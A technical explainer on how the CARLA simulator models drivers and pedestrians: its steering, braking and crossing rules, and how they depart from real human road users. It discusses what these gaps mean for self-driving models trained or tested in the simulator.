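# Simulated pedestrians and real ones: how driving simulators depart from human road users, and what this does to models trained or tested in them

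## What driving simulators are for, and how they can differ from the street

A driving simulator is a computer program that models a road, the vehicles and people on it, and the sensors of at least one car. Developers use simulators to train self-driving software and to test it before it is used on public roads. The car that the software drives is called the ego vehicle. The simulator controls all other vehicles and people, usually by rules that its programmers wrote. If real pedestrians behave differently from the simulated ones, software trained in the simulator can make mistakes on the street.

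Simulated time advances in small steps, such as a thirtieth of a second to match a camera recording 30 frames per second. At every step, the driving software receives an observation, which includes camera images, the car's speed and perhaps distances from a lidar (a laser scanner). It returns an action, typically three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. The simulator applies the action to a physical model of the car, moves the other vehicles and the pedestrians, registers any collision, and renders what the sensors would record from the new positions. In CARLA, the open-source simulator used in much of the research on simulated pedestrians, a server program computes the physics and renders the scene while client programs control the road users, according to CARLA's documentation.

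A simulation step can take longer to compute than the time it represents. In *Realistic pedestrian behaviour in the CARLA simulator using VR and mocap*, Martín Serrano, Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2023) could not run their set-up faster than two frames per second with the vehicle's sensors on. This hardly matters when only software is being tested, because the simulator can pause its clock until the step is finished, but it matters a great deal when a live person in a virtual-reality headset plays the pedestrian.

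Driving software traditionally works in stages. Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a pedestrian standing at the kerb 20 metres ahead. Prediction estimates what the people and vehicles in the scene will do over the next few seconds. Crossing prediction is the narrower task of classifying, from video or body pose, whether a pedestrian will cross in front of the vehicle. Planning picks a path and a speed, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands.

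Not every system has all of these stages. In *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built a pipeline with no separate prediction stage. Its perception network sorted pixels into five classes, one of which combined pedestrians and vehicles, and its planner switched between five states, one of them a stop for hazards. They compared it with two end-to-end networks, which map camera images straight to driving commands. One learned by imitating human drivers and the other by trial and error, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions.

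### Training data and tests

CARLA's introductory tutorial describes using the simulator to produce synthetic training data and to test driving software with no risk to hardware or other road users.

Synthetic data is appealing because it comes with labels. A perception network learns from images in which every pedestrian is marked, and a simulator can mark them automatically because it holds their exact positions. Learning by trial and error needs no labels, but it does need a great deal of driving, which a simulator also supplies. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, trained driving agents entirely on synthetic data in CARLA's maps, using software that simulates up to 10.5 million agent steps per second.

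In a test, developers instead put finished software in the simulated car and count its collisions and other failures. A flaw in the simulator distorts that count, so software that drives badly may pass. If the flaw is present during training, the model can learn behavior that works only around simulated people.

Tests come in two kinds. An open-loop test scores the software's output against a fixed recording, so the software's decisions don't affect what happens next. A common score is the average displacement error (ADE), which is the distance between the predicted and recorded positions, averaged over all the time steps of the path. If a prediction misses by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 metres at three successive steps, its ADE is 0.5 metres. Researchers also use ADE to score predictions of where a pedestrian will walk.

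When ADE is used to score planned driving, it can rate a plan that leaves the road better than a safe one. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) gives an example based on a recording of a person driving at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h is safe, but it falls some 8.3 metres further behind the recording every second and has an ADE of 18.75 metres. A plan that keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an ADE of 0.90 metres.

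In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. When the software brakes, the simulated car slows, and the software must respond to the camera view from the car's new position. Small errors can then build up, and the test shows whether the software recovers from them. Other road users may still not respond to the ego vehicle, even in a closed-loop test. In log replay, they repeat recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, so a pedestrian will walk into the side of a car that has stopped in their path.

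### CARLA

CARLA grew out of work at the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona. According to Unreal Engine's *CARLA democratizes autonomous vehicle R&D with free open-source simulator* (2019), it was inspired by earlier work there by Germán Ros and his supervisor Antonio López, who began SYNTHIA, a collection of synthetic street images, in 2015. Dosovitskiy and colleagues presented CARLA in 2017 as a layer on top of Unreal Engine 4, a commercial game engine, with one town for training and another for testing. Among the alternatives, open-source racing simulators had no pedestrians, junctions or traffic rules, while commercial games such as Grand Theft Auto V had lively cities but gave researchers little control over them and no detailed feedback when a car broke a traffic rule.

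CARLA's developers have since added AI-controlled pedestrian navigation, in July 2019, and the three-dimensional positions of pedestrians' joints, in November 2021, according to its release history. In December 2024 they moved to Unreal Engine 5.5 but kept the older version going because some users depended on functions and models that had not yet been moved, according to CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024). The current release, CARLA 1.0, runs on Unreal Engine 5.8 and comes with 15 maps, 26 vehicles and 37 pedestrians, according to CARLA's website. It was available by November 2026, when TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced its contribution to running Autoware in CARLA 1.0.

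Published experiments lag behind these releases, so a paper's date is a poor guide to which version of CARLA it used. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña, 2026), a tool for generating videos of simulated pedestrians, still used version 0.9.13, released in November 2021.

CARLA is popular largely because it is free, including its towns and characters. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pointed out that equipping and running even one robotic car takes more money and staff than most research groups have, and that one car is far from enough to collect the rare cases. A short Python program can control everything in CARLA, and its public Leaderboard provides a standard set of driving tasks on which different groups can compare their software. The non-profit Embodied AI Foundation and the Computer Vision Center maintain CARLA, according to its sponsorship page.

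### Why researchers want synthetic pedestrians

Recordings of real streets contain many pedestrians but few crossings. Riaz and colleagues report that crossing events make up fewer than 10% of the frames in the dashboard-camera collections researchers use for crossing prediction, and sudden dashes, jaywalking and pauses in the middle of the road are rarer still. A model trained on such data can score well by nearly always predicting "not crossing".

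Labeling real video is also expensive. Someone has to judge whether each pedestrian is crossing, paying attention or intending to cross, and annotators apply different criteria to these subjective questions. A simulator assigns labels by definition. In ARCANE-PedSynth, a pedestrian counts as crossing when the program has put it into one of five crossing-related states and it is on a driving lane. The label describes the program's variables exactly, but those variables may not correspond to anything in a real pedestrian's mind.

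Simulators are also useful for situations too dangerous to stage on a real street. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave the example of a child running onto the road ahead of the car, which a self-driving system has to handle.

However, a simulator does not produce such cases on its own. Under CARLA's standard rules the crossing rate is only 9%, so Riaz and colleagues wrote their own rules to raise it to as much as 75%. The rare events in a synthetic dataset are those its programmers thought of, in the form they imagined.

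### Appearance, motion and behaviour

The sim-to-real gap, also called the reality gap, is any difference between simulation and reality that makes results in one fail to hold in the other. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025), a CARLA benchmark built on recorded human movement, distinguishes three kinds of simulator fidelity, each with a corresponding kind of gap.

The appearance gap is the part of the difference between simulator and street that comes from how rendered scenes and simulated sensor data look. At dusk, a real camera records a dark coat as a grainy smudge, while a renderer may draw it with a crisp outline.

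The motion gap comes from the gait and posture of simulated pedestrians and the way they start, stop and turn. A person about to step off a kerb may first turn their head and shift their weight, whereas a character with only a stock walking animation starts walking without doing either.

The behaviour gap comes from how simulated road users decide where, when and whether to go, and how to respond to others. A person at the kerb may let a fast car pass and walk out ahead of a slow one, while a simulated pedestrian may set off only because its route crosses the road.

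Motion and behaviour overlap somewhat. Hesitating at the kerb, for example, is both a decision and a visible movement. But a simulator can get one right and the other wrong, as when it replays a flawless recording of a human walk at a moment when no human would have started to cross.

Better graphics solve neither of these problems, because other code sets each pedestrian's position and pose before the simulator draws a frame. In 2025, CARLA's developers connected the simulator to Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that restyles the simulator's output from a text prompt, with different architecture, weather or lighting (MattRoweEAIF, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, 2025). This changes how the scene looks but not why pedestrians cross. Ramesh and colleagues criticize several platforms, including CARLA, for combining photorealistic scenes with pedestrians that still follow simple rules. They argue that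 models trained on these platforms learn that people always cross in a straight line or yield predictably.

How much each gap matters depends on the software's input. For a detector that works on single images, appearance matters, and posture does to some extent, but the reason somebody is on the road matters little. A crossing predictor that receives only the positions of a person's joints doesn't process the image itself, so a difference in gait can reduce its accuracy far more than a difference in lighting. For a planner that receives positions on a map, nearly all the gaps that matter are in behaviour.

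Comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot, writes in *openpilot 0.11* that a policy trained in a hand-coded simulator "will learn to cheat using artifacts of the simulator". This is a developer's experience with driving models in general, not a measurement involving pedestrians, but the mechanism would apply to pedestrians too. If simulated pedestrians always stopped for cars, nothing would train a policy rewarded for progress to brake for them.

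Closing the behaviour gap requires measuring how real people behave before writing rules to imitate them, so more careful programming alone would not be enough. Martín Serrano and colleagues list the lack of empirical knowledge about how real road users behave as a limitation of simulators, separate from unrealistic sensors and physics.

### The measures

Time-to-arrival (TTA) is the time until a vehicle reaches the crossing point at its present speed. A car 40 metres away at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) has a TTA of 4 seconds.

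Gap acceptance is a pedestrian's decision to cross ahead of an approaching vehicle. If 100 people each face a car 4 seconds away and 30 of them cross, the acceptance rate for a 4-second gap is 30%. Riaz and colleagues give a rule in which a simulated pedestrian sets off only if the time until the nearest vehicle arrives is longer than the sum of a personal threshold (3 to 6 seconds), a safety buffer (0.5 to 1 second) and the crossing time. With the lowest values and a 7-metre road crossed at 1.4 metres per second, the gap must exceed 3 + 0.5 + 5 = 8.5 seconds, or 85 metres for a car travelling at 10 metres per second. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that, in practice, a willing pedestrian commits to crossing once the ego vehicle is 10 to 40 metres away, which is 1 to 4 seconds at that speed.

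Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the conflict point, where the two paths cross, and the other reaching it. If a pedestrian clears the point at 10.0 seconds and the car arrives at 11.2, the PET is 1.2 seconds. Unlike TTA, which is a forecast made during the approach, PET measures how close the encounter actually was.

Average precision at 50% overlap (AP50) scores detectors, which draw boxes around the pedestrians in an image. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. If both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is 10 pixels too far to one side, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. That is an overlap of 60%, so the detection counts as correct. If the box is off by 15 pixels, the overlap drops to 45% and the detection counts as wrong.

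The detector also attaches a confidence to each box. Going down the list from the most confident, one notes at every correct box what share of the boxes so far were correct, and averages these shares over all the real pedestrians, with zero for anyone missed. Suppose an image contains three pedestrians and the detector returns a correct box, a false one and another correct one. The shares are 1, 2/3 and 0, and the AP50 is about 0.56. (Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth this calculation.)

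The F1 score suits yes-or-no questions in which one answer is rare, such as whether a pedestrian will cross. It combines precision, the share of people the model flags as crossing who do cross, with recall, the share of actual crossers it flags: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If 10 of 100 pedestrians cross and a model flags 12 people, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is about 0.73. A model that never flags anyone would be right about 90 of the 100 people but have an F1 of zero.

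Riaz and colleagues report an F1 score of 89 (some papers multiply the score by 100) for a crossing predictor trained only on their synthetic clips. The test clips also came from CARLA, though from a different simulated town, so the score does not measure how well the predictor would do with people on a street.

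## How CARLA drives its cars, and how human drivers differ

In CARLA, a component called the Traffic Manager drives the cars around the ego vehicle. Real pedestrians watch approaching cars when deciding whether to cross, so the way these cars drive limits what a model can learn about crossing from a simulated street.

CARLA's Traffic Manager drives the cars whose autopilot a user has switched on. According to the documentation page *Traffic Manager*, the program reads the position and velocity of every vehicle and pedestrian at each simulation step, then processes each car it controls in four stages. The localization stage extends the car's path, the collision stage checks it for obstacles, the traffic light stage handles signals and junctions, and the motion planner converts the result into steering, throttle and brake commands.

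The program that drives CARLA's cars records only each pedestrian's position, heading, velocity and size, plus the nearest point on a driving lane. The file *ALSM.cpp* maintains these records. They don't include gaze or posture, so the cars cannot respond when somebody looks over their shoulder before stepping out.

### Paths, obstacles and junctions

The Traffic Manager represents each lane as a chain of waypoints along its centre line. In CARLA's *LocalizationStage.cpp*, a car's path is a list of waypoints that reaches 15 metres ahead, or as far as the car travels in 2 seconds if that is further (4 seconds above 60 km/h). The cars have no destination, and where the road forks, the program picks a branch at random.

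By default, a car may change lanes when another vehicle is 20 to 50 metres ahead in its lane and the neighbouring lane is free. The code for this skips anything without a planned path, including pedestrians, so a person walking in the road never causes a lane change.

The collision stage does take pedestrians into account. An older build of CARLA's *CollisionStage.cpp* shows the method, and CARLA's *Constants.h* gives the current values. The program lays a strip along the path in front of the car, as wide as the car and about 2.5 + (0.36v)² metres long, with v the car's speed in metres per second. The strip is 11.5 metres long at 30 km/h and 27.5 metres at 50 km/h. The squared term equals the stopping distance of a car that brakes at about 3.9 m/s².

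The program then draws a box around each nearby pedestrian and enlarges it by the distance that person walks in 1.5 seconds. At 1.4 metres per second, this adds 2.1 metres. If the box touches the strip, the program treats the pedestrian as a hazard and slows the car.

Under this rule, a person standing at the kerb waiting to cross has a speed of zero, so their box doesn't grow and the car drives past. But a walking person's box grows in all directions, including sideways. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres between its side and the edge of the lane, so anyone walking along the pavement within about 1.25 metres of the lane can make it brake, even if they don't intend to cross.

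CARLA's traffic light stage (*TrafficLightStage.cpp*) stops cars at yellow and red lights. At junctions without signals, it makes each car stop for at least 2 seconds and then lets the cars in one at a time, in order of arrival. The file contains no rule for marked pedestrian crossings. The queue does not follow traffic law either, and CARLA's documentation warns that a car already on a roundabout may yield to one trying to enter.

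### The steering law

The motion planner steers by a method called pure pursuit. It picks a target point on the path, at a straight-line distance d ahead of the car, and steers along the circular arc that leads there. If α is the angle between the car's heading and the straight line to the target, this line is a chord that spans an angle of 2α at the circle's centre, so d = 2R sin(α), where R is the arc's radius. The curvature, 1/R, is therefore 2 sin(α)/d.

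In CARLA's *MotionPlanStage.cpp*, d starts as the distance the car covers in one second, limited to between 3 and 10 metres. The program multiplies the curvature by a tuning factor of 1.32 and works out how far to turn the front wheels.

Suppose a car travelling at 36 km/h is half a metre off the centre line but points straight along the lane. The target is 10 metres away, so sin(α) is 0.05 and the curvature is 0.01 per metre, or 0.0132 with the tuning factor. The resulting arc has a radius of 76 metres, and a car of ordinary length follows it by turning its front wheels about 2 degrees. As the car returns to the line, α shrinks and the wheels straighten.

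This calculation has no random element. A user can shift the target point sideways with the lane offset setting, which is zero by default. The only automatic offset makes buses and trucks swing wide when they turn at junctions. CARLA's developers also tuned the controller to suppress weaving. According to their comments in CARLA's constants file, a stronger steering response at 60 km/h made cars weave around the lane centre for more than 6 seconds, while with the response they chose, cars settled in 1.1 seconds.

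Pure pursuit cuts corners in bends because the car heads along the chord while the lane follows the arc. The greatest distance between chord and arc is R − √(R² − d²/4), where R is now the radius of the bend. When d is small compared with R, this is close to d²/(8R).

| Bend radius | How the code sets d | d | Cut, d²/(8R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m, at 60 km/h | one second of driving | 16.7 m | 1.4 m |
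| 25 m, at 60 km/h | at most 10 m | 10 m | 0.5 m |
| 25 m, at 60 km/h | limited by curvature | 6.3 m | 0.2 m |
| 11 m, at 29 km/h | one second of driving | 8 m | 0.7 m |
| 11 m, at 29 km/h | limited by curvature | 4.2 m | 0.2 m |

On the 11-metre turns in CARLA's map Town10, the developers measured a cut of about 1.4 metres, roughly twice what the formula gives. Geometry alone would produce a cut that large only if d were 11 metres. The rest of the cut came from the dynamics of the simulated car, which takes time to follow a steering command.

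The developers treated this as a defect. Their comments describe cars turning before the lane does and crossing into the next lane, or into oncoming traffic on left-hand bends. The code now limits d to √(8R × 0.2), which keeps the geometric cut to about 0.2 metres. It also slows cars before a bend to keep their sideways acceleration to at most 3 m/s², which limits them to about 20 km/h on the 11-metre turns.

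### How people hold a lane

In their comments, the developers compare the simulated cars with the lane they should follow, never with recordings of human drivers. A car that stays exactly on the centre line is perfect by that standard, but human drivers don't drive that way.

The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) measures how far a car typically strays from its average position in the lane. In a Dutch road test of how medicines affect driving, people drive about 100 kilometres of motorway at a steady 95 km/h, and sober drivers typically have an SDLP of around 20 centimetres. If the positions follow a normal distribution, such a driver spends about a third of the time more than 20 centimetres from their average position, and 5% of the time more than 40 centimetres from it. A CARLA car on a long, empty straight should have an SDLP close to zero.

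The motorway figure is only a rough guide to city streets, which have parked cars, cyclists and lower speeds. Some of the sideways movement there is also deliberate, as when a driver moves over to give room to somebody walking along the edge of the road. If the 1.8-metre car in a 3.5-metre lane moves over by half a metre, the gap between the car and the lane edge on the pedestrian's side grows from 0.85 to 1.35 metres. CARLA's steering law has no term for pedestrians, so its cars stay on their line and either slow down or drive past.

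Drivers also cut corners on purpose, because a wider arc allows more speed for the same sideways acceleration. On a right-angled turn with a radius of 11 metres, a driver who cuts the corner by 1.4 metres follows an arc with a radius of about 14.4 metres and can go 14% faster. The cut that CARLA's developers removed as a bug may therefore be close to what an impatient human would do. It also brings the car 1.4 metres closer to anyone waiting at the inside of the corner.

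### Slowing and stopping

When the collision stage reports a hazard, the motion planner picks a new speed. It measures the distance from the car to the pedestrian's enlarged box and subtracts a safety margin, 2 metres by default. If the car is travelling below about 58 km/h and the person is crossing in front of it, the planner sets a target speed of 12 km/h. The car keeps approaching at that speed until it is 2.2 metres from the box, and then brakes fully.

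Suppose a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of a CARLA car travelling at 36 km/h. The car reacts only to pedestrians within a strip about 15.5 metres long in front of it, so it continues at full speed for nearly 2.5 seconds. In that time the pedestrian walks 3.4 metres and may already be leaving the lane.

A human driver can start braking much earlier. If the driver sees somebody waiting 40 metres ahead and decides to let them cross, gentle braking at 1.25 m/s² is enough to stop in time. Two seconds later the car has slowed to 27 km/h and is still 22.5 metres away, and the pedestrian can see that it is slowing. These figures are calculated for one possible driver. Many drivers don't yield at all, and how many do depends on the crossing, the speed of the traffic and local habits.

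The biggest difference is that a car in CARLA slows for a pedestrian only if the pedestrian is already moving, so it never slows to let a waiting pedestrian cross. On a real street, a driver can slow first and the pedestrian can set off in response.

CARLA's cars do slow down gently for things marked on the map. They brake at a planned 2 m/s² before bends. From 3.5 seconds away, they also slow towards 15 km/h for a traffic light and 10 km/h for a stop or yield sign. They slow even for green lights, because the code doesn't check the light's colour. A pedestrian who took slowing as an offer to yield would therefore often be wrong.

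CARLA's cars brake abruptly at the end of a stop. The motion planner sets the throttle to zero and the brake to its maximum for what the code calls an "emergency stop", which includes stopping for a red light, a wait at a junction or a blocked exit as well as for a close obstacle. Braking from 15 km/h at 8 m/s², about what a car can manage on a dry road, takes half a second and 1.1 metres. A driver braking at 2 m/s² takes two seconds and 4.3 metres.

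To save computing time, users can turn on a hybrid mode that simulates physics only for cars within 70 metres of the ego vehicle. Every 0.05 seconds, the Traffic Manager moves each car outside that radius along its waypoints by the distance it should have covered, which is half a metre at 36 km/h. In an emergency stop, it leaves the car where it is, so the car goes from its current speed to a standstill in a single step, without braking. If a user turns on this mode without designating an ego vehicle, for example to record a street from a fixed camera, every car moves this way.

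### What pedestrians and models miss

Cars in CARLA therefore never drift slightly while the driver is distracted, move over to make room for a pedestrian, or slow down early to let one cross. According to CARLA's *Parameters.cpp*, the Traffic Manager doesn't update a vehicle's lights unless the user asks it to, so brake lights and indicators may not come on either.

CARLA's pedestrians would make little use of such cues, but models that learn from the traffic might need them. In CARLA, a car slows for a pedestrian after the pedestrian has stepped out, so a crossing predictor trained there on the speed of the approaching car cannot learn that somebody is likely to step out because a car has slowed. On a real street, it could miss the crossings that begin when a driver yields.

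If the ego vehicle's software learns to drive by imitating these cars, it learns to pass people waiting at the kerb and to brake late for people in the road. Software that only shares the road with these cars gets little practice with drivers who swerve around a pedestrian or stop unexpectedly to let one cross. How much either problem affects driving in practice has to be tested, because it can't be determined from the code.

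### Reproducible traffic and randomised drivers

Developers have good reasons to keep simulated traffic simple. A developer comparing two versions of driving software wants both to face the same situations. According to CARLA's documentation, the Traffic Manager produces the same traffic every time under the same conditions if the simulator runs in synchronous mode with a fixed random seed. The traffic diverges once the two versions drive differently, because other cars react to the ego vehicle, but any difference then comes from the software under test. Log replay is also repeatable, though the recorded cars don't react. Simple rules also make failures easier to diagnose. If a car always holds its line, a collision with it is unlikely to result from a random swerve.

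CARLA's *TrafficManager.h* lets users who want more variety set each car's lane offset, speed, following distance and chance of changing lanes, as well as how often the car ignores pedestrians, other vehicles, lights and signs. Random lane changes and all forms of rule-breaking are off by default.

The default speed also needs checking, because the older documentation gives it as 70% of the speed limit, while the current code sets it to the limit. On a 50 km/h street, cars in two experiments with "default" traffic could be travelling at 35 km/h in one and 50 km/h in the other, which leaves pedestrians less time to cross in the second.

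Randomising these settings restores some of the differences between drivers. Some cars will drive faster than others, some will follow closely, and some will keep to the left of their lane. A model trained on this traffic at least can't rely on every car having the same speed and position in its lane.

Giving each car a random lane offset doesn't restore the variation within one driver's journey. If a user gives 100 cars offsets with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, their positions at any moment show a realistic spread, but each car still holds its own line, with a standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) near zero. A script could change the offsets continuously to imitate wandering, but the cars would wander in the same way whether or not somebody was walking at the edge of the road.

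The percentage for ignoring pedestrians can also mislead. The collision stage makes a new random draw at every step, so a setting of 50% makes every driver overlook the pedestrian in about half of the steps, rather than making half of the drivers inattentive. At 20 steps per second, the chance that a car overlooks a pedestrian for a whole second is then about one in a million. Even with a setting of 90%, the chance is only 12%. To get a mixture of attentive and inattentive drivers, a user has to set some cars to 100% and leave the others at zero.

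None of the settings makes a car yield early. A user could write a script that detects people at the kerb and slows approaching cars, since the Traffic Manager accepts a new target speed at any time. The script would need rules, based on measurements of real drivers, for which drivers yield, how far away they begin to brake and how hard they brake.

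## How CARLA decides where and when a pedestrian walks

CARLA's cars never slow down to let a waiting pedestrian cross, so the crossing depends on when the pedestrian decides to go. The pedestrians follow a crossing rule, although descriptions of the simulator often state that they have no crossing logic. Before a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the program checks a traffic light and searches for vehicles within 6 metres. The rule does not account for a vehicle's speed or how soon it will arrive.

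CARLA calls its pedestrians walkers. A typical script creates a walker, attaches an AI controller to it, starts the controller and gives it a destination. In CARLA's *WalkerAIController.cpp*, starting the controller adds the walker to a "crowd", a list of moving bodies managed by Recast & Detour, an open-source navigation library. The library then calculates the walker's position at each step, and CARLA places the walker there with its own physics switched off.

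### A destination and a route

A script can set a walker's destination or have CARLA choose one at random. The sample code in CARLA's *release 0.9.13* (2021) also starts walkers at random locations. Each time a walker arrives, the program picks another random point on a pavement, until the simulation ends. These walkers therefore have no reason to make a particular trip, such as crossing the street to reach a bus stop or a shop.

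CARLA finds a route using a navigation mesh, a map of walkable surfaces, each with a weight per metre. It distinguishes pavement, crosswalk, road and grass, and has a separate type for blocked areas. CARLA multiplies the length of each stretch by its weight and searches for the chain of surfaces with the lowest total. It then draws a short line through that chain and adds a point wherever the surface changes, for example from pavement to crosswalk.

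For these calculations, CARLA's *Navigation.cpp* models every walker as a cylinder with a radius of 0.3 metres and a height of 1.8 metres, whether the figure on screen is a child or an adult. The default top speed is 1.47 metres per second. Scripts can change each walker's speed, and 1.39 metres per second is a common choice.

CARLA's documentation and code differ on which surfaces walkers prefer. In *Generate Pedestrian Navigation*, a guide for version 0.9.16, a table describes crosswalks as a second option where there is no pavement, and grass as closed unless the user allows a percentage of pedestrians to walk on it. Further down, the guide lists grass among the surfaces open by default. The code lets all walkers use both crosswalks and grass, and gives them the same weight per metre as pavement when planning routes. A walker with default settings will therefore cross a street twice if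 that makes the route slightly shorter.

### Crosswalk or open road

When a script starts a walker, CARLA draws a random number to decide whether that walker may use the road outside crosswalks. The share of walkers allowed to do so is a setting that starts at zero in CARLA's *Navigation.h*, so by default walkers can cross only at crosswalks. If no chain of pavements and crosswalks leads to the destination, the walker goes to the end of the best partial route and then gets a new destination.

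The draw happens only once per walker. A user who raises the share after starting 50 walkers changes nothing for those 50.

Even walkers that are allowed to use the road mostly avoid it, because CARLA counts a metre of road as ten metres of pavement when it plans a route. To reach a point directly across a road 7 metres wide, walking straight over counts as 70 metres. If the nearest crosswalk is 20 metres along the street, the detour counts as 20 + 7 + 20 = 47 metres, since crosswalk counts the same as pavement, so the walker takes the crosswalk. The direct route wins only when the crosswalk is more than about 31 metres away. If the destination is further along the street, beyond the crosswalk, using the crosswalk adds no detour, and the walker has hardly any reason to cross elsewhere.

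This is a rough model of jaywalking. Like real people, the simulated pedestrians cross mid-block when the proper crossing is far away. But the route search ignores cars, so it gives an empty lane at night the same penalty as four lanes of fast traffic.

### Stopping at the kerb

CARLA decides when a walker crosses once the walker reaches the edge of the road. While building the route, code in *WalkerManager.cpp* adds an instruction to stop and check at any point where the walker leaves a pavement or grass for a crosswalk or open road. Points further across the road get no such instruction, so the walker checks at the kerb and not again in the middle, unless there is an island that the mesh marks as pavement.

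Once the walker is within a metre of the point, the program runs the check at every simulation step. CARLA's *WalkerEvent.cpp* gives the order:

1. If the walker has spent 60 seconds on this check, it gives up and gets a new random destination.
2. If the traffic light is green or yellow for cars, the walker stands still.
3. Otherwise, the program looks for a vehicle within 6 metres, in the direction of the far side of the crosswalk. If there is one, the walker keeps waiting. If not, the walker sets off.

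The walker does not turn its head during any of this. The program calculates a direction for the search but doesn't move the figure to match.

In the second step, the program checks the traffic light whose stopping point for cars is nearest to the walker. CARLA's code allows for a distance limit here, but the check doesn't use it. So a walker at a crosswalk 200 metres from the nearest junction still waits for that junction's light to turn red, although the light doesn't stop the cars passing in front of the walker. On a map with no traffic lights, the program skips this step.

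CARLA compiles its list of traffic lights only once in each run of the client software. If a script then loads another town, CARLA does not add the new town's lights to the list. Walkers there check the first town's lights or none at all, so a dataset recorded across several towns in one run can contain two kinds of behaviour at red lights.

### What six metres allows

A walker moving at 1.47 metres per second takes 2.4 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 33 metres in that time. If the car is between 6 and 33 metres away when the walker steps into the lane, the search does not detect it, and unless the car brakes, it will reach the crossing point before the walker has left the lane.

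| Speed of the car | Time-to-arrival at 6 m | Distance covered while the walker crosses one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.2 s | 6.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.7 s | 20 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.4 s | 33 m |
| 70 km/h | 0.3 s | 46 m |

Six metres is enough only if the car is travelling below about 9 km/h. (Whether one measures to the centre of the car or to its front bumper shifts these figures by a couple of metres, which hardly matters at 50 km/h.)

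How often this goes wrong depends on the traffic. If 600 cars an hour use the lane at 50 km/h, spaced at random, there is a 28% chance that at least one is between 6 and 33 metres away when the walker reaches the kerb. Traffic lights lower the risk at junctions, where the nearest cars should be stopping for red, but not at a crosswalk in the middle of a long street.

A second lane makes the problem worse, because crossing 7 metres takes 4.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 66 metres. The search also reaches less far along the second lane. It extends 6 metres in a straight line from the walker, and the middle of that lane is 5.25 metres from the kerb, so it covers only 2.9 metres to either side there.

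The rule can also keep a walker at the kerb unnecessarily, because it treats a stationary car in the search area exactly like a moving one. The walker can be held back even by a car that has stopped a few metres away to let them cross. A person would take the stopped car as an invitation to cross and would be wary of one approaching at 50 km/h.

The standoff normally ends well before the 60-second limit. Every 4 seconds, CARLA's navigation code checks for walkers that have moved less than half a metre and gives them a new random destination. It skips walkers that the program has paused, such as those waiting for a light, but the stop-and-check rule lifts the pause before checking for vehicles. A walker waiting for a car therefore counts as stuck, usually within 4 to 8 seconds, and may turn around and leave.

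Driving software that learns by trial and error doesn't learn from this behaviour how giving way works on a real street. If it stops for a walker at a crosswalk, the walker may stay put and then wander off, so the software has lost time and gained nothing. If it keeps going, the walker may still step out when the car is 10 metres away.

### After stepping off

A walker crossing the road can still respond to traffic to some extent, because crowd steering stays active until the walker reaches the other side. In steps of at most a tenth of a second, Detour compares possible speeds and directions for each walker. It estimates how soon each option would lead to a collision with something nearby, then picks one that balances avoiding a collision with heading for the next point on the route. Walkers on a pavement avoid each other in the same way.

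Cars are included in the same crowd as pedestrians. At each step, CARLA's *WalkerNavigation.cpp* gives Detour the position, heading and size of every vehicle but not its speed, so a moving car is in effect treated as a parked one that appears in a slightly different place each time. The navigation code then surrounds each car with a box that leaves a margin of 0.8 metres at the sides and rear and 1 metre at the front.

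Walkers respond only to what is within 10 metres of them. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, while the walker moves about a metre. This range may be enough for the walker to stop short of a car already passing in front of it, or to walk around a stopped one. But a walker can't speed up in response to a car 20 metres away, and it has no rule for turning back.

Avoiding a collision is therefore mostly up to the driver. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. Under the 6-metre rule, a walker can step out when the car is 8 or 10 metres away. In a closed-loop test, the resulting collision would count against the driving software, although braking could not have prevented it. In tests with free walkers, recording the ego vehicle's distance when each walker steps off would allow these cases to be counted separately.

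In very crowded scenes, some cars may also be left out of the crowd, which holds at most 500 bodies, counting both walkers and cars. If a script starts 480 walkers and 50 cars, at least 30 of them don't fit. Neither the 6-metre search nor the steering can account for a car that is left out.

### Why so few walkers cross

Riaz and colleagues attribute the 9% crossing rate of CARLA's walkers to a fundamental limitation of the navigation mesh, which they say "treats road surfaces as obstacles". They write that when a user simply creates walkers and leaves them to the AI controller, almost none cross the road.

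This is close to the truth as a description of the default behaviour but partly wrong as an explanation, because the mesh does contain the road, as a surface with its own type and cost. Walkers stay off it because the share of walkers allowed on the road is zero until the user changes it. Riaz and colleagues used version 0.9.13, but the setting is older. According to CARLA's *How to generate the pedestrian navigation info*, the guide for version 0.9.8, pedestrians stay off the road unless the user specifies a percentage of them that can walk on it.

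Crosswalks are open to every walker, so the ban on open road also doesn't explain the figure on its own. A default walker whose destination is across the street will use a crosswalk if one connects the two sides. Allowing the same walker onto the open road mainly changes where it crosses, and adds crossings only where there is no crosswalk or the detour to one is long.

The short length of the clips probably explains much of the rest. Clips in PedSynth, an earlier dataset by the same group, last about 20 seconds. A walker at top speed covers 29 metres in that time, so one that starts at a random point on a long block will often not reach a crosswalk before the clip ends. If it does, it may have to wait for a light, possibly for longer than the clip lasts. In ten minutes, the same walker could cover almost 900 metres and would probably cross several streets.

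The 9% applies to particular maps, clip lengths and settings, so other users of CARLA should expect a different number. A direct test would be to run the same walkers on the same maps twice, with the share at zero and then at 100%, and count the crossings. The cost calculation suggests that the second run would have more mid-block crossings, but that the total would rise much less than one might expect from opening every road.

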